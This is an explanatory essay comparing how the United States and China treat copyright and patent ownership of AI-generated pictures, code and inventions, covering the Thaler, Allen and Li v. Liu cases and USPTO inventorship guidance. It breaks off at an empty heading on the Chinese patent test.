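# Who owns what AI makes: intellectual property in AI outputs as industrial policy in the United States and China

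## What an AI output is and what it means to own one

An AI output is a text, an image, a piece of code, a design or an invention that an AI system produces, either on a person's instructions or on its own. Every legal system now has to decide whether anyone can own these outputs, which in practice means whether anyone can go to court to stop other people copying or using them. The United States and China, the two largest centres of AI development, are both still working out their answers, and some officials, judges and scholars think the economic effects could be large. They ask whether money, the use of AI or the data it produces would move from one country to the other if only one of them let people own what AI makes.

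Ownership depends heavily on how much of the output came from a person. In an AI-assisted work, a person supplies the expressive or inventive content and uses the system as a tool, while in an AI-generated work the system supplies that content. The country singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, released a song in 2024 for which another singer recorded the vocal and an AI model, built from Travis's old recordings, turned it into Travis's voice. The U.S. Copyright Office explains in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) that it registered the recording because the team had used AI as a tool and not to generate expression. If someone asks an image generator for a cartoon spaceship and keeps whatever comes back, the image is AI-generated. Much commercial use probably falls between these two cases.

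### What each right lets its owner stop

Owning something intangible means having a right to stop others from doing something with it. Five kinds of right matter here, and they differ in what the owner can stop, how long they last, and what it takes to get them. A "sui generis" right (Latin for "of its own kind") is a purpose-built right outside copyright and patent law. The table's example is the American right in the layout of computer chips.

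| Right | What the owner can stop | How long it lasts | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Copying, adapting, performing or broadcasting the work | Usually the author's life plus at least 50 years (plus 70 in the US) | Original expression by a human author; no application |
| Patent | Anyone making, using, selling or importing the invention | Generally 20 years | A new, useful and non-obvious invention, a human inventor, and an application that a patent office examines |
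| Trade secret | Others taking or revealing the information by improper means | As long as the secret holds | Commercial value that comes from secrecy, and reasonable steps to keep it |
| Contract | Whatever the other party promised not to do | As long as the agreement runs | The other party's consent |
| Sui generis right (US chip layouts) | Copying the layout, or selling chips that contain the copy | Ten years | An original layout and a timely registration |

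Copyright lasts a long time, but its scope is limited. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, explains in *What is intellectual property?* (2020) that copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, but generally not the idea itself, procedures or mathematical concepts. The US Supreme Court has rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which effort alone could earn copyright, and requires a very small amount of creativity.

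A patent lasts for less time than a copyright but protects more strongly, because it works even against a rival who independently came up with the same invention. In exchange, the applicant has to describe the invention well enough for someone with average knowledge of the field to reproduce it, and the patent office publishes the description. A company that would rather not publish can rely on secrecy, but then it has no claim against a competitor who works the invention out alone or takes the product apart. Contracts are weaker still in one respect, because they bind only the people who agreed to them. An AI provider can promise its customers whatever rights exist in the outputs, but it cannot give them a copyright that the law does not recognize.

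Congress has created sui generis rights for chip layouts, in 1984, and for boat hulls, in 1998. When the Copyright Office asked the public whether AI outputs should have one, most of those who addressed the idea opposed it. The Office thought the two earlier laws had been used too little to offer much guidance. The United Kingdom's ordinary copyright statute includes something close to such a right. It protects a computer-generated work with no human author for 50 years and gives the right to whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating the work.

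### A picture, a program and a drug candidate

Suppose a company uses a model to make a picture for its packaging, write a program that schedules its deliveries, and design a molecule that might treat a disease.

If an employee generates a picture by typing a prompt and uses it unchanged, the company has no US copyright in it, because in the Copyright Office's view prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result. (The Office based that view on the technology generally available in January 2025 and left room to revisit it.) A competitor may copy the picture exactly and print it on its own boxes. If the employee had fed in her own drawing, copyright would cover whatever parts of the drawing were still visible in the output. If she retouched the picture creatively, or arranged several such pictures into a brochure, the company could own the retouching or the arrangement, but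 the raw pictures would stay free to copy. A picture that serves as a logo can also be a trademark, no matter who or what drew it, but the trademark only controls its use to identify goods and services.

The company's chances seem better in China. Courts there look for human intellectual input, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), and one Beijing court has found it in a user's prompts and adjustments.

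Even a full copyright in the program would cover only the code as written, so a rival could still write its own program to do the same job. If the model wrote all of the code and nobody reworked it, the company has no US copyright in it. But the company can run the program on its own servers, make customers sign a licence, and keep the source code secret so that competitors cannot copy it. If a leak or careless release makes the code public, the company can sue anyone who took it, but the code is no longer secret and strangers may use it.

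Copyright does not protect the molecule, because a chemical structure is not expression. The company needs a patent, and in both countries an inventor must be a natural person. China's patent office confirmed this in examination rules that took effect in January 2026, which bar applicants from listing an AI system as an inventor. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that in September the Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, added that a person who makes a substantial innovative contribution to an AI-generated creation can count as its inventor. If the company's chemists contributed enough, it can keep rivals from selling the drug for the life of the patent. If they did not, secrecy will not protect the drug for long, because other firms can analyse the pill once it is on sale. The company would still have a kind of sui generis protection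 in the United States, where regulators hold off generic copies of a newly approved drug for some years whether or not anyone holds a patent.

If the company owns none of these outputs, it therefore loses the picture entirely, may lose little on the program, and might never bring the drug to market, because someone must pay for clinical trials before the drug earns anything. People arguing about "AI outputs" in general tend to treat these cases alike, but evidence about pictures will not settle much about medicines.

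### Training, infringement and ownership

Most public argument about AI and copyright is about training, and people easily apply conclusions from that dispute to outputs. The packaging picture raises three separate issues.

The training issue is whether the developer needed permission to use the vast stock of images its model learned from, many of them under copyright. In the United States the argument is over fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Infringement depends on how closely the picture resembles an existing work. If it is too close to one photographer's work, the photographer may have a claim against whoever made or used it, even if the training was lawful. Ownership determines what the company can do when a competitor copies the picture.

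Any combination of answers is possible. A government could let developers train on anything but refuse ownership of the results, or restrict training and grant ownership. A picture can also be lawful to make and sell even if nobody owns it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* series treats the copyrightability of outputs in its second part and training in its third. China's Supreme People's Court took up both subjects, along with harmful outputs, in a single set of 24 provisions issued on 7 September 2026. It gave rules on harmful outputs. A provider can be liable if someone notifies it that its system is generating infringing content and it fails to act in time, and a user can be liable for deliberately prompting a system to produce such content, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). These rules mainly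 concern people's faces, voices and reputations. *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, by the lawyer Sarah Zhao, adds that in copyright cases courts may make developers produce records of their training data. The judges did not settle whether AI-generated content can have copyright or how courts should treat unauthorised training on copyrighted works. They acknowledged serious disagreement during drafting and said the courts needed more experience.

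The same week, China's National Copyright Administration published a copyright plan for 2026–2030. The CADE Project's *China sets out copyright plan for 2026–2030 with AI training rules* (2026) reports that the plan proposes a fair-use system for training data. That would help Chinese developers build models. It would not determine whether a Chinese company owns the AI-generated picture on its box, though the two subjects are easy to confuse.

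### Borders and national treatment

Intellectual property rights are territorial. Each country grants them under its own law, and they apply only inside that country, so whether copying infringes a right depends on where the copying happens. A company that wants to patent a molecule in both the United States and China must get a patent from each country's patent office. An international system run by WIPO lets it start with a single application, but each country still decides whether to grant the patent.

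Copyright needs no application, and a treaty provides much of its protection across borders. The Berne Convention of 1886, to which both countries belong, requires each member to protect works from other members as it protects the works of its own nationals, a rule called national treatment. Protection in one country is also independent of protection in the country where the work originated, according to WIPO's *Summary of the Berne Convention*. A later trade agreement, TRIPS, extends both principles to members of the World Trade Organization that have not joined the convention.

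Suppose the company with the packaging picture is in Ohio, American law treats the picture as unowned, and a factory in Guangdong copies it. A Chinese court applies Chinese law and has to treat the Ohio company as it would treat a Chinese one. If a Chinese company would have a copyright in that picture, the Ohio company therefore has one in China, even though it has none in the United States. A Chinese company whose picture Chinese courts would protect gets in Ohio only the protection that American law gives an American company. A firm can thus benefit from a country's copyright law without moving or spending money there, and anyone who claims that generous rules attract investors has to account for this.

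The convention has no rule on machine-made material, so its members can disagree about whether an AI output is a protected work. A sui generis right in AI outputs could fall outside the treaties, depending on its design, and a government might then reserve it for its own nationals.

### When an ownership rule is industrial policy

*The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2023) defines industrial policies as those that explicitly target a change in the structure of economic activity for some public goal. Officials decide that "we promote X but not Y", even if they leave the second half unsaid. The paper counts subsidies, import protection, exemptions from regulation and training for workers as tools of industrial policy. All of them give private firms a reason to move in the direction the government wants.

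This definition can cover a rule about ownership, depending on the rule's purpose. Copyright law has long favoured film studios and software companies, but nobody had to call it industrial policy because its stated aim was to encourage authors in general. A rule that lets people own AI outputs becomes industrial policy when a government adopts it to draw investment into AI. Refusing ownership could also qualify, if officials did it so that their own firms could build cheaply on everyone's outputs. The same rule might therefore be industrial policy in China and ordinary copyright doctrine in the United States, depending on why each country adopted it.

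Chinese officials come closer to saying so openly. On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a five-year plan for intellectual property that calls for better protection rules for AI-generated works, algorithms and platform businesses (An, 2026, *China to Enhance IP Protection Rules on AI by 2030*). Xinhua's *China to bolster IP protection in emerging fields including AI* (2026) links the wider effort to "new quality productive forces", the leadership's phrase for growth led by advanced technology. This makes ownership rules part of an economic plan, but it doesn't settle whether protection will widen or narrow, since a government can improve the rules either way.

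*China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, describes the United States as relying mostly on a few large companies, which the federal government supports with contracts, grants and relief from regulation, while the Chinese state directs much more of the investment itself. The US Copyright Office declined to treat authorship as a tool of competition, arguing that the United States should not bend its constitutional principles because other countries may not share them.

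Some Chinese scholars object too. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (roughly, "How copyright law fulfils its functions in the age of AI"), Wan Yong and Li Yalan (2026) argue that copyright need only let the AI industry run normally and should not add extra incentives for it. If it did, they say, nobody could explain why AI deserves favours that other industries do not get, or what separates copyright from administrative policy, and individual creators would suffer. Their first objection is to the same selective treatment that the economists' definition describes as "X but not Y".

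People disagree about what effect ownership rights in AI outputs would have. Supporters argue that investment and creative work will go to the country where people can own and sell what AI makes. Opponents argue that developers and users already have enough reason to produce AI outputs, so exclusive rights would mainly burden everyone who wants to reuse them. Others argue that ownership of outputs matters little compared with access to training data and computing power.

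The first disagreement is about whether American and Chinese law differ much. In January 2025 the Copyright Office told commenters who feared foreign competition that "no such disparity has yet clearly emerged". The Chinese court did not address the question in September 2026, so China still has no settled national rule to compare with the American one. If the difference is small, it can hardly have much effect on where money goes.

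On investment, The Knot Worldwide, a wedding-planning company, warned the Office that without copyright the United States might fall behind in generative AI. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, replied that in its experience "very little to no innovation" came from hopes of owning outputs. The industry has grown rapidly without clear rights, which supports Hugging Face's view but doesn't prove that clearer rights would have added nothing. The effect on deployment is equally disputed. Companies may hesitate to build products on material they cannot own, or they may adopt AI faster because they can copy one another freely. Data flows are disputed because foreign developers can train on outputs that nobody owns, and a right that applies only within one country may do little to stop them. One worry about the race between the two countries is that each government will hurry to match whatever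 advantage it believes the other has gained, making cooperation on safety harder.

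## How far the United States and China differ on copyright in AI outputs

American and Chinese law agree on more than the public debate suggests. In both countries, an AI system cannot be an author, and people who use AI as a tool keep the copyright in their own contributions. The two countries differ on outputs that a person produces only by writing prompts. The US Copyright Office refuses to register these outputs. Some Chinese courts have granted copyright in them, while others have rejected such claims, and China's highest court declined to settle the matter in September 2026.

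### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied in 2018 to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named his own AI system as the author and told the Copyright Office that no human had contributed to the image. The Office refused, and in February 2022 its Review Board, the last stage of appeal inside the agency, upheld the refusal. Thaler sued Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office. A federal trial judge in Washington ruled against him in August 2023, and the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld that ruling in March 2025.

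Dunning, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *Thaler v. Perlmutter Further Confirms Human Authorship Required for Copyright Protection* that the appeals court applied the rule that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The court found that rule in the Copyright Act and did not decide whether the Constitution also requires it. The Act gives ownership to the author as soon as the work exists, and a machine cannot own property. The Act also usually measures the length of copyright by the author's life, passes some rights to the author's surviving spouse and children, requires a signature to transfer ownership, and treats computers as tools throughout. The judges did not think any one of these provisions proved the point, but they thought the Act as a whole made sense only if authors were human.

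On 2 March 2026, the Supreme Court declined Thaler's request to hear the case. The refusal did not decide who was right, but it left the appeals court's decision in place. That decision binds federal trial judges in Washington, D.C., and judges elsewhere can choose whether to follow it.

The decision is also narrow. Thaler had said that no human contributed, so the judges did not have to decide how much human contribution would have been enough. He argued in court that he was the author because he had built and run the machine, but the judges would not consider this because he had not pressed it before the Copyright Office. Munck Wilson's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* describes the unanswered question as the gap in the ruling. Nearly everyone else who wants to own an AI output wants to be named as its author, so the Office's own test matters much more to them.

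### What the Copyright Office will register

Under the test the US Copyright Office published in January 2025, a person has copyright in an AI output only if she, and not the system, determined enough of its expression. The Office decides case by case, but it firmly holds that prompts alone are not enough.

The U.S. Copyright Office reasoned that a prompt is an instruction that conveys an idea, and copyright does not cover ideas. It tested a long, detailed prompt for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt left out the cat's breed, colouring and pose and much of the room, and the system filled these in. In the Office's view, revising the prompt and trying again does not make the user an author, because she gets another picture to choose from but no more control over it. Picking a picture out of a batch does not make her its author either.

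Some people had compared prompting to the work of Jackson Pollock, who could not predict where each drop of paint would land. The Office answered that the issue was control, not predictability. It reasoned that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the movement of his own arm, while a person typing a prompt has no equivalent control.

This reasoning depends on how image generators behave, and they have improved a good deal since the Office wrote it. Newer ones follow long instructions more closely and can change one named part of a picture while leaving the rest alone. As they get better at this, prompting looks less like rolling dice. The Office could therefore change its position on prompts without a change in the statute.

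The artist Kris Kashtanova made "Rose Enigma" by drawing a masked face with roses in pen, feeding the drawing into an image generator and asking for a photorealistic version. The US Copyright Office registered the work, but only for the human drawing still visible in the result, including the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems and rosebuds. A competitor could reuse the realistic skin and lighting, which came from the model, but not the drawn composition.

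Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-software company Invoke, made "A Single Piece of American Cheese" without a drawing. He started with a generated picture, then marked out one area after another and had the model redo each, about 35 times in all. The US Copyright Office first refused to register the work. At the end of January 2025, after Keirsey supplied a time-lapse video of the process, the Office registered his selection, coordination and arrangement of the AI-generated pieces. He therefore owns the way the picture fits together but not the individual pieces, which nobody owns. The video probably made the difference, because it showed the Office choices that are not visible in the finished picture.

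The Office had already applied the same reasoning to a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, in 2023. It registered the text and the arrangement of words and pictures but excluded the images generated with Midjourney. Applicants must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and say what the human contributed. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works on these terms, so an American who wants some protection for an AI-assisted picture can usually get it by doing some of the work herself.

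### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen is challenging the rule on prompts in federal court in Colorado. He used Midjourney to make "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, and told the Copyright Office that he had entered prompts and revisions at least 624 times. The Office refused registration in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, according to McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, and Allen sued in September 2024.

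The Office had been willing to register the parts that Allen edited by hand. Reed Smith's *How to Navigate the Distinction Between AI-Generated Material and AI-Assistive Use* explains that the Office wanted him to give up any claim to the AI-generated material and that he refused. He also declined to hand over his prompts, saying they were confidential. That may have been a sensible commercial decision, but it left the Office with only the number of steps, 624, and no way to see what they had contributed.

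Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* sets out the positions of Allen and the Copyright Office. Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on the Supreme Court's 1884 decision that a posed photograph of Oscar Wilde could be copyrighted because the photographer had arranged the sitter, the costume and the light. The Office replies that Midjourney determined what the picture looked like, and that time, effort and repetition cannot replace human creation. The camera comparison is Allen's best argument, but it is weaker than it looks because Wilde's photographer arranged physical things for the camera to record, whereas Allen described things and Midjourney determined how they would look.

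The government filed its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) on 16 January, along with its own request for judgment without a trial. McBrayer expected a ruling in the second or third quarter of the year. The case was still pending at the end of May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026). The Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* page listed no decision at the end of August. The losing side will probably appeal, so a final answer could be years away.

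The money at stake has grown. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports a legal fight over Tung Tung Sahur, an internet character that looks like a cartoon stick and that someone created with seven prompts. If Allen cannot get a copyright with 624 prompts, nobody will get one in this picture with seven, however famous it becomes.

### Li v. Liu and the Changshu ruling

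Chinese courts first ruled on machine-made material in 2019, and they disagreed. The Beijing Internet Court held that a report generated automatically by a legal database was not a protected work because no natural person had created it. Later that year, a court in Shenzhen gave the technology company Tencent copyright in a stock-market article written by its software, reasoning that Tencent's staff had chosen the data, the templates and the conditions that triggered the software.

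The best-known case began in February 2023, when a man named Li used Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make a photorealistic close-up of a young woman in evening light. He posted it on the social platform Xiaohongshu. A few days later a blogger named Liu cropped out his watermark and used the picture to illustrate an article, and Li sued.

The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li in November 2023. Its summary of the case, in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025; roughly, "Model cases involving AI"), explains why the picture qualified as a work. The picture clearly belonged to the field of art and had a definite form. Li had put thought into it from the first idea to the final choice, by picking the model, writing prompts and negative prompts (which list things to leave out) and setting the parameters. The picture was original because it differed recognisably from earlier works and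 his choices and corrections reflected his own taste and judgment. Nobody had produced evidence that he had not made it independently. The model could not be the author because Chinese law recognises only people and organisations as authors. The court held that Li was the author and ordered Liu to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about 70 dollars.

In the case, the court had the process demonstrated, and changing a single prompt or parameter produced a different picture. The Beijing judges took Li's adjustments as signs of personal expression. The U.S. Copyright Office makes a very similar observation, that outputs vary from one attempt to the next, but concludes that the user is not in control and so is not the author.

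Li is often said to have used more than 150 prompts, but most were single words or short phrases, many of them in the negative list, and he entered them over a few rounds. Allen's 624 are rounds of prompting and revision, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Measured in rounds, Allen put in far more effort, but he has so far not obtained copyright.

A court in Changshu, in Jiangsu province, followed the Beijing approach. Lin Chen had used Midjourney and Photoshop to make a picture of half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. Two companies used the picture online without permission, and one of them also built a large inflatable version. The court ordered an apology and awarded 10,000 yuan for copying the picture. It found that the inflatable did not infringe, because anyone may use the idea of a half-heart completed by its reflection.

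In Changshu, the Chinese court protected Lin's picture as a whole, whereas the American Office would have separated Lin's changes from Midjourney's work. The Office would probably have registered part of the picture too, because Lin had edited it by hand. Commentators usually count the case as a second victory for prompting despite the hand editing, and Cao Bo (2026), in *AIGC著作权保护与知识生产的体系冲突及协调路径* (roughly, "How copyright in AI-generated content conflicts with the production of knowledge"), treats it as a continuation of Li v. Liu.

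### Courts that asked for proof

Later rulings have been stricter, mostly about evidence. In Zhangjiagang, also in Jiangsu, a designer named Feng used Midjourney to create pictures of a translucent, butterfly-shaped children's chair and posted them online with his prompts. A local company then sold similar chairs. Feng lost in court because he could not reproduce the pictures or provide records of how he had arrived at them, and because the court found that his fairly simple prompts did not show enough individual creative choice.

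The Beijing Internet Court itself took a similar position in a case it publicised in 2025. A claimant named Zhou said he had used AI to create a picture of a cat-shaped crystal pendant, and that a company had used it without his permission. He no longer had the original record of how he made it, so he submitted a later reconstruction. The court said that anyone claiming copyright in an AI output must prove their creative contribution, and that a later simulation does not prove it. The ruling is the clearest statement so far of a generation-record requirement, under which a user who wants to own an output must have saved the prompts, settings, drafts and edits when making it.

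The same court granted copyright in 2023 and refused it in 2025 under the same view of the law. The outcomes differed because Zhou, unlike Li, could not show the process used to make the work.

In 2025, a company argued in Shanghai's Huangpu District court that it held copyright in its prompts as written texts, after other people had used them to generate similar pictures. The court found that the six sets of prompts merely listed styles, subjects and materials and were ideas rather than original writing. Under this ruling, a prompt writer who has no copyright in a picture cannot rely on copyright in the prompts instead, at least when they are as bare as these. The court did not decide who owns the pictures.

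Several Chinese scholars want the courts to go further. Zhang Jinping (2025), in *构思决定论视野下生成式人工智能生成物的版权保护* (roughly, "Copyright protection of generative AI outputs and the theory that conception decides"), argues that judges reached the early rulings by treating the AI system as a kind of camera. This works for photographs because the photographer pictures the result and the camera records it mechanically, but a generative model turns the user's idea into a picture in its own way. Overlooking this difference, he argues, leads judges to look for originality in the idea instead of the finished picture, and to compare ideas when deciding whether one work copies another.

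Zhang would keep the camera comparison but require that the user had a definite picture in mind, controlled the system well enough for her conception to cause the result, and has a record to prove it. This test is still more generous than the American one, since a user could in principle meet it with prompts. But the control requirement is close to what the Copyright Office demands, and a user who accepts whatever the model returns would fail it in either country.

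Wan and Li, who also doubt that copyright should favour the AI industry, come even closer to the American position. They argue that the machine's involvement weakens the causal link between a person's actions and the output, and that long, elaborate instructions do not necessarily restore it. Cao objects to protecting AI-generated content in general but would let people own a collection they selected and arranged from it, which is already the Copyright Office's rule.

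### The Supreme People's Court leaves a blank

Lower courts had reached different results, and many people hoped the Supreme People's Court would decide whether an AI output can have copyright. The 24 provisions it issued in September 2026, known as the Opinions, include five on intellectual property, but none states whether it can.

The omission was deliberate. The Supreme People's Court (2026) wrote in its announcement that it had left such questions open and would address them by suitable means when conditions were right. Li Jian, the judge who heads its intellectual property division, told reporters that copyrightability was one of two questions left out because the drafters were too divided, according to the Beijing Youth Daily (2026).

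Court officials who worked on the Opinions give fuller reasons in a commentary, which An Ranran (2026) reports for the business outlet Yicai in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (roughly, "Top court clarifies rules for AI intellectual property cases"). Chinese law requires a work to be created by a human, to be original, and to have some form of expression. Scholars and judges strongly disagree about whether AI outputs can meet these conditions. The officials added that no country had yet set a rule on the question that China could draw on.

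The last reason is only partly right, because Britain has a rule on computer-generated works, though Parliament wrote it in 1988, long before generative AI. The drafters may have meant that no country has a rule designed for generative AI, which would be fairer. The first reason, that Chinese judges and scholars disagree among themselves, is a better explanation, and the rulings on Li's picture and the butterfly chair support it.

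The Opinions settle some related questions, including who counts as the inventor when a person uses AI. On copyright, they address infringement. A company cannot escape liability by saying a machine produced the copy, and courts should match each party's responsibility to its control over the output. A user who knew or should have known of an earlier work and generates something substantially similar to it infringes unless an exception such as fair use applies. So a person with a good claim to own an AI picture in China may still face an infringement claim over it.

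Zhao notes that the Opinions are judicial policy, not a statute or formal judicial interpretation, although they carry considerable practical authority. They do not settle whether AI outputs are copyrightable, so a judge in Beijing can keep following Li v. Liu, a judge in Zhangjiagang can keep requiring more of claimants, and neither would be departing from national guidance.

This may not last. The intellectual property plan of July 2026 takes up the subject, and so does the outline of China's overall national plan for 2026–2030, which the court quoted in its announcement. The outline calls on officials to explore rules on who owns AI-generated material. The US government has made no comparable commitment.

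### One picture under both systems

Suppose a designer makes a poster image with 150 prompts over an afternoon. She gives the model no drawing of her own, does not edit the image afterwards, and saves every step.

An American who generates an image with AI must register it before she can enforce copyright in it in the United States. She must disclose that AI generated the image, and the Copyright Office will ask her to exclude the AI-generated part from her claim. Because AI generated the whole image, she has nothing left to register. She could sue the Office, as Allen did, and wait for a ruling.

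In China copyright arises without registration, so she can go straight to court when someone copies the poster. She shows the judge her prompts, settings and discarded versions, and explains why she made her changes. She has a good chance of winning in a court that follows Li v. Liu, though she may not be awarded much money. A stricter judge might rule against her even with complete records, if the prompts look routine. She would probably lose in any court without the records. National treatment allows American as well as Chinese designers to bring this case.

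Small changes to what the designer does alter how the two countries compare, as the table shows. The Chinese column is less certain because it rests on a few local rulings.

| How the person made the picture | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Let the system run with no human contribution | No copyright | No copyright |
| Typed one short prompt | No copyright | Probably none |
| Wrote 150 prompts and kept the records | No copyright, unless Allen's argument succeeds | Copyright in some courts |
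| Wrote 150 prompts and kept no records | No copyright | Probably none |
| Fed in her own drawing, still visible in the result | Copyright in the drawn part | Probably copyright, perhaps in the whole picture |
| Edited or arranged the output creatively | Copyright in the edits or arrangement | Copyright, perhaps in the whole picture |

The two countries flatly disagree only in the third row. In the last two rows, the designer gets some protection in both countries, but the amount differs. An American firm that wants to own its poster can reach one of those rows by having a designer rework the image, which takes a few hours.

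### Whether the gap is large enough to matter

In January 2025, the Copyright Office wrote that no disparity had "yet clearly emerged". It knew about Li v. Liu but did not think one Chinese trial court's decision amounted to a national policy.

On the opposite view, it seems odd to say that there is no clear disparity between two countries that treat the same act so differently. Li owns the copyright in a picture that he made with a few rounds of short phrases, while Allen has none in a picture that took him 624 attempts. Cao, who dislikes the trend, thinks that Chinese judges have been moving towards protection and that its supporters have been winning the scholarly argument as well. The Beijing Internet Court put Li v. Liu first among its model cases almost two years after deciding it, so it still stands by the decision.

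But the later rulings mostly favour the Office. The butterfly chair and cat pendant cases show that a Chinese user cannot count on owning what her prompts produce, and since September 2026 the country's highest court has said in effect that the question is unsettled. The sums awarded have also been small, at 500 and 10,000 yuan. A company deciding where to build a business on AI images might get copyright in China, depending on the judge and the company's own records, but would get none in the United States unless a person did some of the creative work. The difference is real, but it applies to one way of making things, and an investor could reasonably treat it as minor.

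The size of the gap between the two countries could matter more for firms that generate material in bulk, such as stock-image libraries or advertisers whose systems produce thousands of pictures a day. These firms have the most to gain from a generous rule, but neither country clearly protects their output. They cannot afford to have a person edit each picture, which rules out protection in the United States. Protection in China is uncertain because the courts that have protected AI images there looked for individual choices in each one, and no one is likely to write 150 considered prompts for each of several thousand pictures.

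The gap could also close through a change in American law. If the Colorado court accepts Allen's argument and higher courts agree, prompts alone could be enough to secure copyright in an output in the United States. American law would then be more generous than Chinese law if Chinese judges were still divided on the question.

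## How both countries treat inventions made with AI

American and Chinese law are closer on inventions made with AI than on pictures made with AI. Both countries accept only people as inventors, let them use AI as a tool, and refuse a patent when no person contributed enough to the invention. They word the test for "enough" differently, and judges in both countries have not yet decided how it applies to an invention that came largely from a modern AI system.

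### Why patents matter more for drugs, chips and materials

Copyright does little for the industries that governments usually call strategic, because the value of a drug, chip or battery material lies in what it does. Only a patent stops a rival from analysing a battery material and making it.

How much a patent adds depends on how easily others could copy the product without one. Drug companies depend on patents most, because a pill is expensive to prove safe but cheap to copy. Chipmakers depend on them less. A competitor can see a transistor's structure under a microscope but not the hundreds of factory steps used to make it, many of which companies keep secret. An AI system that finds a better way to etch silicon could therefore earn its owner a good deal without a patent.

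Inventors must disclose an invention to patent it. Both countries normally publish an application 18 months after filing, whether or not they later grant the patent. *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), quotes a 1966 US Supreme Court opinion that called the patent monopoly "a reward, an inducement, to bring forth new knowledge". A Chinese company can read an American patent and use the invention wherever the owner holds no patent. A government that refuses patents on AI-generated inventions loses some of this disclosure, because companies have more reason to keep their findings secret, including findings that matter for safety.

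### The American test

Stephen Thaler, whose machine-made picture led to the American copyright ruling, had already tried to patent two inventions. According to Justia's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), he listed an AI system called DABUS as the sole inventor, and the USPTO refused. The Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in August 2022, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 2023. Because the Federal Circuit hears patent appeals from the whole country, its ruling binds trial judges everywhere in the United States, unlike the copyright ruling.

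The Patent Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The judges reasoned that this word ordinarily means a human being and that nothing in the Act pointed to another meaning. They found "no ambiguity", according to Alston & Bird's *Patent Case Summaries August 10, 2022* (2022). They said they were not deciding whether people who invent with AI's help can have patents.

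The USPTO took up that question in February 2024. It borrowed the Pannu factors, a three-part test named after a 1998 case that courts use to decide which members of a team count as inventors. A person must contribute significantly to the idea of the invention, the contribution must not be trivial compared with the whole, and it must go beyond explaining known science to the real inventors. The USPTO applied this test even to someone working alone with an AI system. At least one person had to pass it for each claim, a numbered statement in a patent that defines what others may not do.

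The 2024 guidance added that giving an AI system a problem did not make someone an inventor, though wording a prompt to draw out a particular solution might. Recognising that an output was valuable was not necessarily enough, and neither was owning the system. Someone who built or trained a system to solve a specific problem could qualify. The USPTO also published two worked examples, about a gear assembly for a remote-controlled car and a cancer drug. In both, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Issues Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024), the people could be inventors if they contributed significantly and recognised that they had an invention.

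In November 2025, under a new director, the office withdrew all of this. USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) is much shorter and applies the same test to every invention, however the inventor used AI. The three-part test now serves only to sort out which of several people to name. AI systems count as tools, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and they can "generate ideas" without becoming co-inventors. What remains is the traditional test of conception, which works like this:

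1. The examiner or judge takes one claim and lists everything in it.
2. She asks whether a person had all of those things in mind, as "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention".
3. She checks that the idea was a specific solution. A goal or a research plan does not count.
4. She asks whether someone with ordinary skill could have made the invention work from that idea without extensive research or experiment.
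5. She looks for a detailed description by the inventor, since without one nobody can later prove that the idea was complete.

Much of this wording comes from a 1994 case about the drug AZT. Scientists at the company Burroughs Wellcome had the idea of using AZT against HIV, and government scientists then ran tests showing it worked on the virus in human cells. The Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists alone were the inventors on most of the patents, because their idea was complete before the tests came back and testing someone else's idea does not make a person an inventor.

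The test is harder to apply when the idea comes from a machine. Suppose a woman gives a model only a goal and it returns a finished design. Once she has read the design, she can describe every element, so she seems to pass. One could answer that the idea has to form in the inventor's own mind, and that reading a finished design does not meet that requirement. The 2024 guidance leaned that way, citing a case in which someone had taken an invention from its real inventor and merely appreciated it. But when a model supplies the design, she has not taken it from another inventor. The 2025 text describes AI as a tool of the person "who conceived the claimed invention" but does not explain how to tell whether someone did.

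Two patent lawyers, Rich and Borella (2025), think the change is one of emphasis. Both versions of the guidance rest on the same court decisions, but the new administration wants examiners to read those decisions more flexibly and grant more patents. If that is right, a patent may be easier to get but no easier to defend, because courts will judge its validity by the case law and not by the patent office's more flexible reading.

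The USPTO said its new guidance carried out a January 2025 executive order on American leadership in AI, according to IPWatchdog's *USPTO Issues New AI Inventorship Guidance, Snubs Vidal’s Approach* (2025). Earlier in 2025, the Copyright Office had declined to adjust its authorship rules for the sake of competition. So by the economists' definition, the American inventorship guidance is closer to industrial policy than American copyright practice is, although the order was about AI in general and the underlying law did not change.

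### The Chinese test

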